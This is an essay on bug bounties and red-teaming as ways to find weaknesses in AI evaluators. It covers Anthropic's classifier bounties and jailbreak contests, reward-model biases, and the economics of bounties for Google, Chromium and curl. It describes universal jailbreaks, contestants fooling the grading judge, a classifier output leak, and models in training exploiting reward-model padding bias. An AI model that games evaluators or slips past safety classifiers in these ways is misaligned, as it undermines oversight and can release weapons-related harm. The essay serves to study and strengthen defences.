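# Bug bounties and red-team communities as searchers for weaknesses in AI evaluators

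## Evaluators, their errors and the people who look for them

A bug bounty is a payment offered to outsiders who report flaws in a system. Red teaming is trying to make a system fail so that its owner learns where it is weak. Software companies used both for years before AI developers adopted them, and AI developers now use them to test their evaluators. An evaluator is a system whose assessment of a text or an action determines whether the developer blocks, rewards or passes it, so an error in the assessment leads to a wrong decision. Searchers are the outsiders who look for these errors. Some do it for prize money, some for recognition from their peers, and some because they enjoy it.

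### Kinds of evaluator

A safety classifier checks what goes into a model or comes out of it and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of a classifier system for its Claude models, a user can get a mustard recipe but is refused instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution, then had a language model produce sample questions and answers of each kind and trained the classifier on them. The paper behind the announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals as restricted. After every token (a word or a piece of one) of the model's answer, the part of the system that checks output estimates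 the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

A reward model scores answers while a developer is still training a model. If the model in training writes two answers about how long to boil an egg, the reward model might give one 0.8 and the other 0.3. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring one more likely. Reward models learn to score from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the standard training objective as the expected score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

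A judge is a person, program or language model that decides whether an entry in a contest or test counts as a success. For example, a language model might compare two other chatbots' plans for a weekend in Lisbon and pick the one that better follows the request. In a bounty contest, the judge's verdict also decides who gets paid. In Anthropic's public contest on its classifiers in February 2025, a Claude model compared each answer a contestant extracted with the answer of a model without safeguards, and passed the entry if enough details matched.

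### Missed harm and wrongful block

Evaluators make two kinds of error. A missed harm (a false negative) lets harmful content through, and a wrongful block (a false positive) stops harmless content. A classifier that allows a question about how to make mustard gas has missed a harm, and one that refuses a request for a mustard recipe has made a wrongful block. Lowering a given classifier's threshold for blocking catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests.

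Anthropic measured how often its classifiers missed jailbreaks and how often they refused harmless requests. Its researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Without the classifiers 86% of the prompts worked, and with them 4.4% did. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. An earlier prototype had withstood two months of paid attempts to break it, but it refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy. A better design can reduce both kinds of error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that lowered refusals on production traffic to 0.05% and that red-teamers found harder to break.

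Reward models and judges don't block anything themselves, but they can make much the same errors by scoring a bad answer too high or a good one too low. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. Anthropic's contest judge failed to grade about 1% of submissions, and a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

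A weakness is a kind of input on which an evaluator reliably gives the wrong verdict. It matters more than an isolated error because anyone who knows about it can use it again. The extreme case is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Missed harms are also harder to learn about than wrongful blocks. Someone whose harmless request is refused notices at once and may complain, whereas someone who extracts a dangerous answer has good reason to keep quiet. This is one argument for paying people to report what they find.

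### The money pump and the padded answer

A standard example in decision theory is the money pump, a series of trades through which an outsider profits from an agent's inconsistent preferences. An agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts out holding A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered to what it holds. It ends up with the same A but $3 poorer, and the trader can start again.

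Philosophers use the story to argue that circular preferences are irrational. The obvious reply is that an agent who foresees all three offers will take the first trade and decline the second, ending up with C, which it likes better than A, for a dollar. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this and rearranges the offers. The trader first offers to let the agent keep A for $1. If the agent declines, it may have B, and if it declines B, it may choose between C and keeping A for free. The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would choose C over A, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus a dollar. The agent prefers A even at that price, so it pays $1 to keep what it already had.

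A reward model cannot look ahead in this way because it scores each answer separately, so the simple pump is the relevant one. Some judges give circular verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare the answers of three chatbots pair by pair. GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on about 4% to 8% of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. Both models are long out of date, but *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on juries of AI judges, still discusses such cycles as a threat to reliable rankings.

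A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot have circular preferences, because numbers have an order, but it can be inconsistent in another way, by giving different scores to equally good answers. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a correct three-line solution of a sum and 0.8 to the same solution with four paragraphs of restatement. A model in training can then gain 0.2 by adding useless padding. Fein and colleagues tested for this fault with grade-school maths problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the unpadded correct answer over the incorrect one, but it picked the padded correct answer at a high rate. Several newer reward models penalised padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored a shorter wrong answer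 above a longer correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, which seems to have caused the opposite bias.

Outside searchers resemble arbitrageurs, traders who profit from inconsistent prices. Searchers gain when the same harmful request fails in one form and succeeds in another. Arbitrage tends to pull the two prices together, and a reported weakness gives the developer a chance to repair it, though searchers may not correct evaluators as arbitrage corrects prices. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the idea to language models. A trader sells a claim in the wording that the model rates as more probable and buys it back in the wording that the model rates as less probable, profiting whether or not the claim is true. In tests on small models, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit staked.

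When a bettor exploits inconsistent forecasts, the size of the inconsistency limits the profit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of a starting fortune that the bettor can extract for certain as D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between two forecasts that should agree. A distance of 0.25 yields a fifth of the fortune. Rewards for finding weaknesses in AI evaluators follow no such formula. A developer sets the prize and an audience grants the reputation, so a searcher may earn nothing for finding a serious weakness, even when a trivial one pays well.

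### The searcher's decision rule

Economists who model bug bounties assume that people compare what they expect to gain with what the search will cost them. In Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, a person searches only if the expected benefit exceeds a private cost, which includes the hours spent understanding the system and whatever else those hours could have earned. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, count reputation as well as money among the gains. Put together, these give a simple rule. Search for a weakness when

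p(R + S) > c

where p is the chance of success, R the money, S the value of the reputation that a find would bring, and c the cost of searching.

Searchers may look for one weakness and ignore another that would do equal harm. In this example, searching for either costs $600 and has a 0.05 chance of success. The first weakness pays $20,000, the sum Anthropic offered in 2025 for the first universal jailbreak in its public contest. Its expected payoff is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, which exceeds the cost, so the search goes ahead. The second pays no money but would bring $200 worth of reputation. Its expected payoff is $10, so nobody who searches only when the expected payoff exceeds the cost will look for it. Even certain success would bring in only $200. At these odds and this cost, money and reputation together must be worth more than $12,000 before anyone following this rule starts.

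Competition lowers each searcher's expected payoff. Suppose a developer invites 100 people, a fifth of them search, each searcher has a 5% chance of finding the weakness, and one finder drawn at random takes the prize. By the formulas of Gersbach and colleagues, the chance that somebody finds it is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)^100, or about 63%. A given searcher's chance of taking the prize drops to about 3.2%, and the expected payoff drops from $1,000 to about $634. That is only slightly more than $600, so each searcher has little reason to stay, even though the developer benefits from the crowd.

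Searchers may also ignore a flaw even when the expected reward outweighs the effort, because they have other uses for their time. In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024), expert bug hunters put no effort into minor flaws when severe ones offer a larger reward for the same work.

The size of S in practice is unclear. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), a survey and interview study, found that hunters ranked money as the top benefit of bug bounties and reputation among the least important motives. But Oyama and colleagues cite an estimate, based on more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, that the supply of reports responds only weakly to the size of the bounty. The original study interpreted this as a sign that money is not the main motive. Both findings can be true, because people who took up bounty hunting for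 the money may still be slow to move when one programme raises its bounties. What people report about their motives is also weaker evidence than what they do.

The cost c can be negative. Gersbach and colleagues allow for this in their model to cover people who get something out of the search itself. Under the rule, such a person should search even with no prize and no audience. Such people exist in AI too. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many people already look for flaws in AI models and share them. Prize money is limited to a small area. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and the bounties described there concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear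 weapons. For a weakness outside such an area, R is zero, so the decision to search depends only on S and c.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of an evaluator's weaknesses that searchers have found. Number the weaknesses from 1 to N, and let f_i be 1 if searchers have found weakness i and 0 if they have not. Unweighted coverage is then

C = Σ f_i / N

This treats a loophole for weapons recipes and a soft spot for long answers as equals. To weight by harm, let h_i be the damage that weakness i would do if nobody repaired it:

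C_harm = Σ h_i f_i / Σ h_i

A developer who runs a bounty cares about something similar. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, the sponsor maximises the value of the bugs found minus the prizes.

Reward models call for another weight. A model in training will exploit whatever raises its score, whether or not anyone has offered a prize for it, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the amplification of surface traits such as wordiness as the most common form of this. Let t_i be how hard a model in training would push on weakness i:

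C_train = Σ t_i f_i / Σ t_i

Here is an invented evaluator with four weaknesses, both sets of weights adding up to 100.

| Weakness | Harm (h) | Push in training (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes some dangerous chemistry answers | 80 | 5 |
| Scores padded answers too high | 5 | 60 |
| Scores confident wrong answers too high | 10 | 30 |
| Blocks questions about household cleaners | 5 | 5 |

A bounty on dangerous chemistry finds only the chemistry weakness, which gives it 25% unweighted coverage, 80% harm-weighted coverage and 5% training-weighted coverage. A team of researchers working without a prize finds the weaknesses involving padding and confident wrong answers, and its figures are 50%, 15% and 90%. The bounty does much better than the team when weaknesses are weighted by harm and much worse when they are weighted by training pressure, and both results are correct.

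Real programmes are harder to score because nobody has the full list of an evaluator's weaknesses. A bounty shows how many weaknesses searchers have found, but not what share of the total that is. Rediscovery, an independent report of a flaw someone has already reported, offers a clue to the total. If most new reports repeat old ones, few flaws probably remain in the places where people are looking, but rediscovery reveals little about flaws elsewhere. Gersbach and colleagues propose planting artificial bugs to attract more searchers. The developer would know how many bugs were planted, so it could also measure what share of them the searchers find.

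The decision rule suggests that where prizes are narrow, outside searchers will find only the evaluator weaknesses that bring money or fame. The rule alone does not settle this, because people also differ in their skills and in what they enjoy. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, argue from the records of 35 software bounty programmes that a large and varied crowd finds bugs that any one searcher would miss. Evidence is needed on how far that variety leads searchers to weaknesses that the prizes do not reward.

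## What software bug bounties show about where searchers look

Netscape launched one of the first bug bounties in 1995, and software companies have since accumulated long records of what outsiders reported and what they were paid. AI developers' bounties are much newer, so the software records are better for checking whether searchers look for the flaws that pay more. If they do, raising the prize for one kind of flaw should bring in more reports of that kind.

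### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised its main bug bounty's prizes, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum prize rose from $31,337 to $101,010 in the top tier, which covers the parts of Google's systems where an attack would have global impact. Prizes for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the eighteen months before the increase with the six months after it. The records cover 957 flaws reported by 487 people. The paper counts each flaw once, however many people reported it, and leaves out finds from special events and grants.

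Economists measure this kind of response with elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity divided by the percentage change in its price. Here it is

η = (% change in flaws found per month) / (% change in average reward per flaw)

An elasticity of 1 means that a 10% higher reward brings 10% more flaws. Google received about 13 more flaws a month after the increase. Wang and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.206 for all flaws together (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.451). At that rate, doubling the average reward brings only about 20% more flaws. This fits the weak response on HackerOne that Oyama and colleagues cite.

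In the top tier the elasticity was 7.24. The number of flaws found there each month rose from 0.33 to 3.33, a 900% increase, while the average reward rose by 124%. But that is only about 6 flaws in the eighteen months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it, so the confidence interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44. The size of the effect is very uncertain, although even the bottom of that range is far above the estimate for all flaws.

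The average reward is also an imperfect measure of price, because it depends on what people find as well as what Google offers. In two other Google bounties whose posted prizes didn't change, the average reward still rose by 76%. Dividing instead by the 222% rise in the top tier's posted maximum gives an elasticity of about 4, which is still a strong response.

A flaw's tier depends on where it is, while its severity rating depends on how bad the attack is. For flaws that Google's reviewers rated high or critical, the elasticity was 0.26, hardly more than for flaws in general. The posted prizes had risen by different amounts in different tiers, so searchers seem to have responded more to the prizes than to the severity of the flaws.

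People who had reported to Google before the increase found more top-tier flaws after it, but fewer flaws overall. About as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals, who treat bounties as a major source of income, moved to the better-paid targets. People who come across flaws during other work had little reason to change what they did.

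Google split off a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar prizes and its own publicity, which complicates the results. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud flaws from the data, the overall rise disappeared, but the rise in the top tier remained. The evidence that money changed what people looked for is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased the total number found. Finds in the lower-paying tiers did not visibly fall, and those in the lowest tier rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Six months is a short period, though, and nobody knows how many of the top-tier flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

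### What outsiders find in browsers

A bounty adds little if outsiders find only what the company's own staff would have found. Web browsers are a good comparison because their developers keep public lists of security reports. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021) covers 21,422 reports from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, from September 2008 to February 2021. Of the valid reports, 9,537 came from outsiders, 4,127 from Google's staff and 7,505 from Google's automated tools.

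Outsiders and staff found different kinds of flaw. Memory bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, made up 43% of staff reports and 22% of outsiders' reports on stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use. A larger share of outsiders' reports concerned the user interface, which anyone can explore by using the browser. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) extended the Chromium records to September 2022 and added 6,066 reports on Firefox. In both browsers, outsiders and insiders reported different types of flaw in different components.

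Outsiders clearly add variety, but the evidence is mixed on whether they find the most serious flaws. In the first study, their reports leaned towards low and medium severity, though about half had no severity label. In the second, outsiders sent more of the critical reports than insiders did.

Rediscovery was fairly rare. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that about 10% of Chromium flaws were reported a second time. Atefi and colleagues counted a second report only if it came from a different person, and they separated stable releases from development releases, which are early versions used mainly by testers.

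| Releases | Outside reporters | Flaws reported again | Mean days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.63% | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.26% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.27% | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.37% | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and flaws in them stayed open about 6.5 times as long. Yet a second person was only twice as likely to find a given flaw in a stable release as in a development release. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testers have already caught the easy ones during development.

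A rediscovery rate of about 10% means roughly nine in ten flaws had a single finder, which suggests that searchers were far from exhausting Chromium's flaws. But quick repairs also lower the rate, because nobody can rediscover a flaw that has been fixed, and Chromium's developers fixed half of all reported issues within eight days. Second reports tended to come soon after the first, and Atefi and colleagues found a steep early decline in rediscoveries even when they ignored the effect of repairs. They infer that people find a small pool of flaws quickly and that others may stay hidden for a long time.

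Searchers converged most often on critical flaws, which earn the highest rewards. But in Chromium they also converged more on low-severity flaws than on moderate or high-severity ones, probably because the low-severity flaws were easy to find. Both patterns fit the searcher's decision rule. The preference for stable releases is harder to explain by rewards, because Atefi and colleagues found no evidence in either browser's reward policies that flaws in those releases earn more. Outsiders may examine stable releases because those are the versions they have.

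Flaws that attackers have exploited provide a rough test of whether searchers find the most harmful weaknesses. Sivagnanam and colleagues identified 170 such flaws in Chromium. Outsiders had reported 92 of them, but the 170 include flaws discovered only after an attack, so these figures don't show that outsiders found them before attackers did. The exploited flaws involved resource management errors more often than outsiders' other reports did, and memory bounds errors less often.

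The evidence for that difference is weak, because only 31 of the 170 exploited flaws had a recorded type. A later study by Atefi and colleagues drew instead on the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and included 37 in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. In their data, memory bounds errors were the type that attackers used most, and outsiders reported many of them. The earlier study found no clear difference in severity between exploited flaws and outsiders' reports, but in the later one 71.4% of exploited Chromium flaws were of high severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports.

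In both studies, attackers favoured stable releases even more than bounty hunters did. In the later one, all the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. The clearest gap in coverage was in Firefox, where attackers most often exploited XPConnect, the component that links the browser's JavaScript to its underlying code, but outsiders seldom reported flaws there. The Firefox data include only 18 exploited flaws, so this could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if searchers and attackers chose targets for different reasons.

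### Why finds dry up

A new bounty usually gets a burst of reports in its first weeks and far fewer later. In their records of 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, Maillart and colleagues found that the rate of discovery fell with time t roughly as

rate ∝ t^(−0.4)

By this formula, a programme receives about 40% as many finds in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many after a year. The curve describes the typical programme, but some behaved differently. Twitter's bounty received reports at an almost steady rate, and reports to the bounty run by the social network VKontakte peaked months after the bounty launched.

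A falling rate could mean that few flaws are left. Maillart and colleagues found another reason, which is that staying with one programme pays a searcher less and less. Let k be the number of flaws that one person has found in a programme, P_k how often people get as far as the k-th flaw, and R_k the total reward by then. The expected payoff is

U_k = P_k × R_k

Within a single programme, R_k grew as k^1.40, but P_k fell as k^(−1.85), so the payoff fell as k^(−0.45). At the tenth flaw it was about 35% of its value at the first. For the payoff to stop falling, the total reward would have to grow as fast as k^1.85, which would soon become expensive. A searcher who spread the same effort over many programmes did better. Across all 35, R_k grew as k^1.24 and P_k fell as k^(−1.05), so the payoff rose as k^0.19 and was about 55% higher at the tenth flaw than at the first. These figures leave out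 the cost of searching, on which Maillart and colleagues had no data.

Searchers moved to new programmes as they opened. In the simplest version of Maillart and colleagues' model, each new programme that opened on the platform in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to an existing programme. The effect was weaker for older programmes than for younger ones, although the researchers had expected older programmes to lose the most. A fall in reports to one bounty may therefore mean only that its searchers have gone elsewhere, so the number of recent finds is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

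In a 1999 report on the limits of software reliability, Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball compared software testing to natural selection. Their theory gives a reason to expect newcomers to find flaws missed by searchers who have left. Developers repair the flaws that a tester's inputs trigger and the others survive, so the same person finds fewer and fewer flaws with more testing. Someone with other skills and habits tries other inputs, which is like a change of environment for the software, and flaws that had been harmless now cause failures. On this theory, the crowd as a whole may keep finding flaws, provided that new people keep joining.

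Maillart and colleagues' data fit the theory in two respects. Individuals' finds within a programme fell off steeply, and programmes with more searchers had slightly more finds per searcher. The number of flaws found grew as the number of searchers to the power 1.10, so programmes with twice as many searchers had about 2.14 times as many finds. But programmes with more flaws to find may also attract more searchers. The data also consist of rewards, so they presumably omit anyone who searched and found nothing, and a count of successful searchers is bound to rise with the number of finds.

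Other evidence for the theory comes from outside HackerOne. In the browser studies, outsiders and staff reported different types of flaw, and Google's reward increase attracted newcomers who were productive immediately. Sivagnanam and colleagues also cite a survey of 25 people by Votipka and colleagues, who found that bounty hunters and in-house testers search and acquire their skills in different ways.

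However, the members of a large crowd can contribute very unequally. By late 2024, the bounty for curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, had made 69 payments to 27 people, and 25 of those payments went to one person, Harry Sintonen. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported these figures on his blog and noted that the best finders understood both curl's code and the protocols behind it. Losing Sintonen would have hurt curl more than losing a dozen occasional reporters, whatever variety they brought.

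AI tools may reduce the variety further. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October 2026 talk, lists people running the same tools as a source of duplicate reports. But one team with good tools can still find many flaws. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI to find 35 of curl's published flaws in about a year, more than any other group or individual had found.

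### curl's bounty and the reviewers' time

Somebody has to read every report. Stenberg said in 2025 that each report to curl took three or four members of its seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

A simple bound shows how this limits a bounty. Suppose that the reviewers have H hours a week, that a report takes a hours in all to assess, and that a share v of reports is genuine. However many reports arrive, the team can confirm at most

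vH / a

flaws a week. With 30 hours a week and 3 hours per report, a fall in the genuine share from 15% to 5% cuts the maximum from 1.5 flaws a week to 0.5. Higher prizes cannot raise this maximum, and they lower it if they attract worse reports.

The curl project opened its bug bounty in April 2019 and paid around $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By the end, the bounty had led to 87 confirmed flaws and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of submissions had once been genuine, but the share dropped below 5% from the start of 2025. The project stopped the payments on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) attributed the decision to a flood of invented flaws written by AI, worse reports from humans too, and reporters who argued that their finds were serious but rarely helped to fix anything. Stenberg suspected that the money was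 a large part of the cause. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise in reports, and Stenberg could not say why curl fared worse.

Reports to curl increased even though bug hunters ranked money first in Akgul and colleagues' survey, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to figures from Stenberg quoted by Willison (2026). Stenberg (2026) reported in the newsletter *Daniel's week* that about ten arrived each day in one week of October. If each took three people half an hour, the low end of Stenberg's estimate, the team needed 15 person-hours a day to assess them.

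Report quality had also improved. According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), invented flaws had practically vanished since the spring. The hundreds of reports from recent months had all involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate, though far too long. Ending the bounty may have driven off people seeking easy money, but AI models also improved during those months, and the curl record doesn't show how much each contributed.

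In terms of the decision rule, people kept searching after the reward R fell to zero, most likely because AI had cut the cost c. Google's 2024 data and the browser records come from a time when searching mostly took human hours. When c is near zero, a small gain in reputation can justify a search, and the prize matters less than it did in those studies.

Attention to curl's flaws was uneven even when searching took little effort. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that whenever curl publishes a batch of flaws and repairs, large numbers of researchers immediately use AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs. Many other reports concerned strange combinations of options that people were unlikely to use. Searchers were looking where their tools could find something quickly, which raises unweighted coverage much more than harm-weighted coverage.

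A free scanning service from Anthropic produced a similar result. In November 2026 it sent curl 45 supposed security flaws at once. The curl team confirmed 5, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the number of confirmations. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year.

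Since October 26, 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers can help assess them. Attackers can read the reports too, but Stenberg accepted that risk for flaws that could do only limited damage, because the team could not keep up with assessing them privately.

### From software to evaluators

Several of these patterns should hold for AI evaluators, because they depend more on people and their time than on code. If a developer triples the prize for one kind of missed harm, experienced searchers will probably move towards it. A bounty on a safety classifier will probably lose searchers as the easy flaws run out and new contests open elsewhere. The work of reviewing reports may limit these bounties even more than it limits software bounties. A developer may need a chemist to judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, whereas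 a curl reviewer can often run a test program that triggers the flaw.

Weaknesses in AI classifiers are harder to repair than most software bugs. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report can take the curl team days, but once they have confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. A programmer changes the few lines that cause it and runs tests to check that everything else still works. A classifier has no such lines. Its verdicts come from numerical weights that are set in training and used for every input, so a change that corrects one verdict can alter others. Suppose a classifier passes a dangerous question about a pesticide. The developer can retrain it on similar questions or lower its threshold for blocking, but the new version may then refuse a farmer who asks how to store the same pesticide safely, and a slightly different dangerous question could still get through.

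This could also change how the number of finds declines over time. In software, each repair removes a flaw, which is one reason later searchers have less to find. If retraining only shrinks a weakness, searchers can find it again, and a steady flow of reports might mean that the developer is failing to repair old weaknesses rather than that searchers are discovering new ones.

Counting is harder for the same reason. Chromium's developers can merge two reports that lead to the same defect in the code. When two differently worded inputs get past a classifier, there is often no identifiable defect, so somebody has to decide whether they represent one weakness or two. A hundred successful inputs might count as five weaknesses under one grouping and fifty under another. Rediscovery rates and coverage both depend on the grouping, so a figure such as Chromium's 10% has no direct equivalent for a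 classifier until its developer decides how to group errors.

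## Anthropic's bounties on its safety classifiers

Since 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for harms that its Constitutional Classifiers miss. The bounties cover a few weapons-related fields, and the largest prizes go to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has published figures on participation, payments and results for most rounds, and these figures are the clearest record of what people find when a developer pays them to break an evaluator.

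### Training a classifier from written rules

A language model without safety training writes the sample questions and answers used to train the classifiers, covering the constitution's permitted and restricted topics. Sharma and colleagues discard any refusals and make many variants of the remaining samples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each variant keeps its original label, so the classifier learns that a restricted request is still restricted after it is translated or reworded.

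Examples from the permitted list improved the detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. The researchers choose a threshold that keeps wrongful blocks below a fixed limit, so a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a laxer threshold and misses more harmful content.

The original design has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier makes an estimate p_k after each of the T tokens in an answer, and training minimises

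L = λ L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. BCE, short for binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that is small when the estimate is close to y and large when it is far from y. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum covers every position, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete. During training, the researchers gradually replace p_k with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This matches how the system works in use, where one high estimate ends the answer.

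### The 2024 prototype test

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these bounties, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, after a Claude model scored the applicants for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of the 405 as active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

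Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model judged each answer against a list of details typical of an unguarded model's answers, and passed it if it scored at least half of an unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's announcement gave a more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours", close to the interval's lower bound.

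None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six by combining several reports.

Partial breaks still earned money, because payments rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to participants who answered a survey about their hours. No report counted as a universal jailbreak, so most of the remaining $92,000 must have gone to partial breaks. That $92,000 averages about $19 per estimated hour of work, or between $12 and $28 given the uncertainty about the hours, though many participants presumably earned nothing.

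One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment mistake that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report as a break of the classifier, although the same mistake in a public product would have let harmful text through.

The bounty on the classifiers also exposed weaknesses in the judge. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Some answers matched many of the listed details simply because they were so long, and others covered a related harmless subject and gave no usable instructions for the forbidden one. Participants had reason to target the judge because it decided who got paid, and it was easier to fool than the classifiers.

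### The public contest of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a newer version. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who had got past the first question, so the figure excludes anyone who failed there.

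The contest opened without prizes. On February 5 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and four teams did in the last two days. The money may have spurred them on, but the amount of work involved could also explain the timing. The safeguards report estimates that the winners needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, which would take just over six days for someone working eight hours a day from the start.

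HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that, of the four teams that passed every level, one used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 because it also rewarded the two teams that had won neither prize. Two more people passed seven levels but not the eighth. Anthropic regraded their entries after finding that its judge had sometimes refused to grade, but the two still did not qualify and received nothing.

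### Larger prizes and newer classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme was invitation-only and ran until May 18. Four days later Anthropic opened a successor programme for the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and public forums.

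The safeguards report from the same month gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 for a bounty, depending on how universal the jailbreak is and how good the resulting answers are. It calculates that a skilled searcher who needs 50 hours to win the top prize earns $520 an hour, but that rate applies only to people who succeed. In the public contest, 4 of 339 participants passed every level. At those odds, someone who puts in 50 hours can expect about $6 an hour, while a specialist who succeeds one time in five can expect $104. The prize is therefore much more attractive to experienced jailbreakers than to newcomers.

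Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four systems. The oldest guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checks input and output separately. The second guarded Claude Opus 4 and uses an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the question. The two-stage system saves money by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and passing about 10% of it to a stronger one. The production system first screens traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. According to Anthropic, this adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

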